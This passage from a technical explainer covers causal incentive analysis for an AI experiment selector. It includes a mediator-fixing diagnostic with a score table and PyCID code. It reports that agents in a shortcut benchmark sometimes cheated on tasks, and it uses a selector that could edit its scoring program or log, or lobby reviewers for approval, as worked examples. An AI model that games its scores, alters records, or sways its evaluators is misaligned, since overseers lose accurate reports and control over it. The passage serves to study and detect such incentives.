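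*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents take them. In its preliminary experiments, agents cheated less when they had strict instructions to follow a scientific process and software that limited their freedom. The researchers did not repeat these experiments across many agents or runs. They also noticed that very open-ended tasks gave agents endless legitimate adjustments to make, which reduced the chance of seeing any cheating. A selector may therefore behave well in a trial because it could make progress easily without the shortcut.

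Together, these studies justify drawing an arrow from the selector to the record whenever the selector can edit the scoring program or the log. A laboratory cannot infer from them how often its own selector would make such edits.

### Holding one mediator fixed

Anyone with a simulation of the laboratory can test whether a particular mediator determines the choice:

1. Calculate the score of every available experiment and rank them.
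2. Pick one mediator and make it behave the same way whichever experiment the selector chooses. Leave everything else free to respond.
3. Calculate the scores again with the same random inputs.
4. See whether a different experiment now comes first.

The calculation is the same as for a path-specific objective, but here it serves as a diagnosis and leaves the selector's real objective alone. In the reviewer example it gives these results, in bits:

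| What stays fixed | TEST | CALIBRATE | LOBBY | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.426 | 0.604 | 0.654 | LOBBY |
| Chance of approval at 0.4 | 0.426 | 0.604 | 0.357 | CALIBRATE |
| Chance of approval at 0.9 | 0.685 | 0.695 | 0.654 | CALIBRATE |
| Rough-test error at 0.3 | 0.426 | 0.357 | 0.654 | LOBBY |
| Rough-test error at 0.1 | 0.639 | 0.604 | 0.695 | LOBBY |

Both variables have an instrumental control incentive, but only approval determines the choice. Trying more than one fixed value, as here, is worthwhile because a single value can give an atypical result.

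The mediator should keep its natural variation. Suppose the rough test's error is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and the laboratory always knows which. The test then yields 0.265 bits on average. Replacing the error with its average, 0.3, would reduce the yield to 0.119 bits and could change the ranking for no good reason.

Fixing one mediator at a time can miss a pair that substitute for each other. Suppose the laboratory has two reviewers, either of whom can approve the precise test. Each independently approves it with probability 0.2, which LOBBY raises to 0.9 for both. Lobbying yields 0.708 bits and calibrating yields 0.597. If we hold one reviewer's probability at 0.2, lobbying still yields 0.666 bits and remains the best choice, so neither reviewer seems to matter. If we hold both at 0.2, lobbying yields 0.333 bits and the selector calibrates instead. The analysis should therefore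 fix mediators that can substitute for each other together as well as separately.

If the scores come from random simulations, their reliability also depends on the number of runs. In the first row, the gap of 0.050 bits between LOBBY and CALIBRATE is twice its standard error only after about 64 simulated campaigns for each action.

A trained selector's network may not follow the formula, so recalculating the formula is not enough. The selector has to choose again in the altered simulation, after enough experience there to learn that the mediator no longer responds. The simulation contains only the arrows that its authors thought of, so this test cannot replace the search for missing arrows.

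### Checking the graph with PyCID

Tracing paths by hand becomes tedious in large diagrams. Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *PyCID*, describe a Python library that does it automatically. The user lists the arrows and names the decision and utility nodes. For the campaign-level selector in the reviewer example, the code is:

```python
import pycid

cid = pycid.CID([
    ("Answer", "Outcome1"), ("Choice", "Outcome1"),
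    ("Outcome1", "Record1"), ("Record1", "Belief1"),
    ("Belief1", "Gain1"),
    ("Choice", "Error"), ("Choice", "View"),
    ("View", "Approval"), ("Approval", "Test2"),
    ("Answer", "Outcome2"), ("Test2", "Outcome2"),
    ("Error", "Outcome2"), ("Outcome2", "Record2"),
    ("Belief1", "Belief2"), ("Record2", "Belief2"),
    ("Test2", "Belief2"), ("Error", "Belief2"),
    ("Belief1", "Gain2"), ("Belief2", "Gain2"),
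], decisions=["Choice"], utilities=["Gain1", "Gain2"])

pycid.admits_ici_list(cid, "Choice")
```

The last line lists the nodes that pass the test for an instrumental control incentive, here every node except the answer. A reviewer can ignore the decision and gain nodes in the list. Deleting gain 2 and the two arrows into it gives the one-step selector and shortens the list to the choice, the first outcome, record and belief, and gain 1. Similar functions cover the other three incentive concepts.

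Once the user adds probabilities, PyCID can also find the best decision and its expected utility. This is enough to run the mediator-fixing test in small models, where the user replaces the probabilities for approval with a constant 0.4 and solves the model again. PyCID can quantify value of information and value of control, but Fox and colleagues left quantifying response and instrumental control incentives to future versions. Its documented incentive tools are for single-decision diagrams.

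Development of PyCID seems to have largely stopped. GitPedia's *Pycid* dates the latest release, version 0.8.2, to September 2023, and Causal Incentives' *PyCID* page still listed that version in December 2026. In Ecosyste.ms' *causalincentives/pycid issues and pull requests*, which appears to date from mid-2024, the request to calculate the size of control incentives was still open, as was a report that the standard installation command had failed. PyCID also depends on the pgmpy library. Newer versions of pgmpy once caused bugs that forced PyCID to stay with an old version, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid*.

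It is therefore safest to install PyCID in a separate Python environment and try it first on a diagram with a known answer, such as the content-recommendation example. The user's influenced opinions should appear in the list when the system is rewarded for real clicks, but not when it is rewarded for clicks predicted by a separate model.
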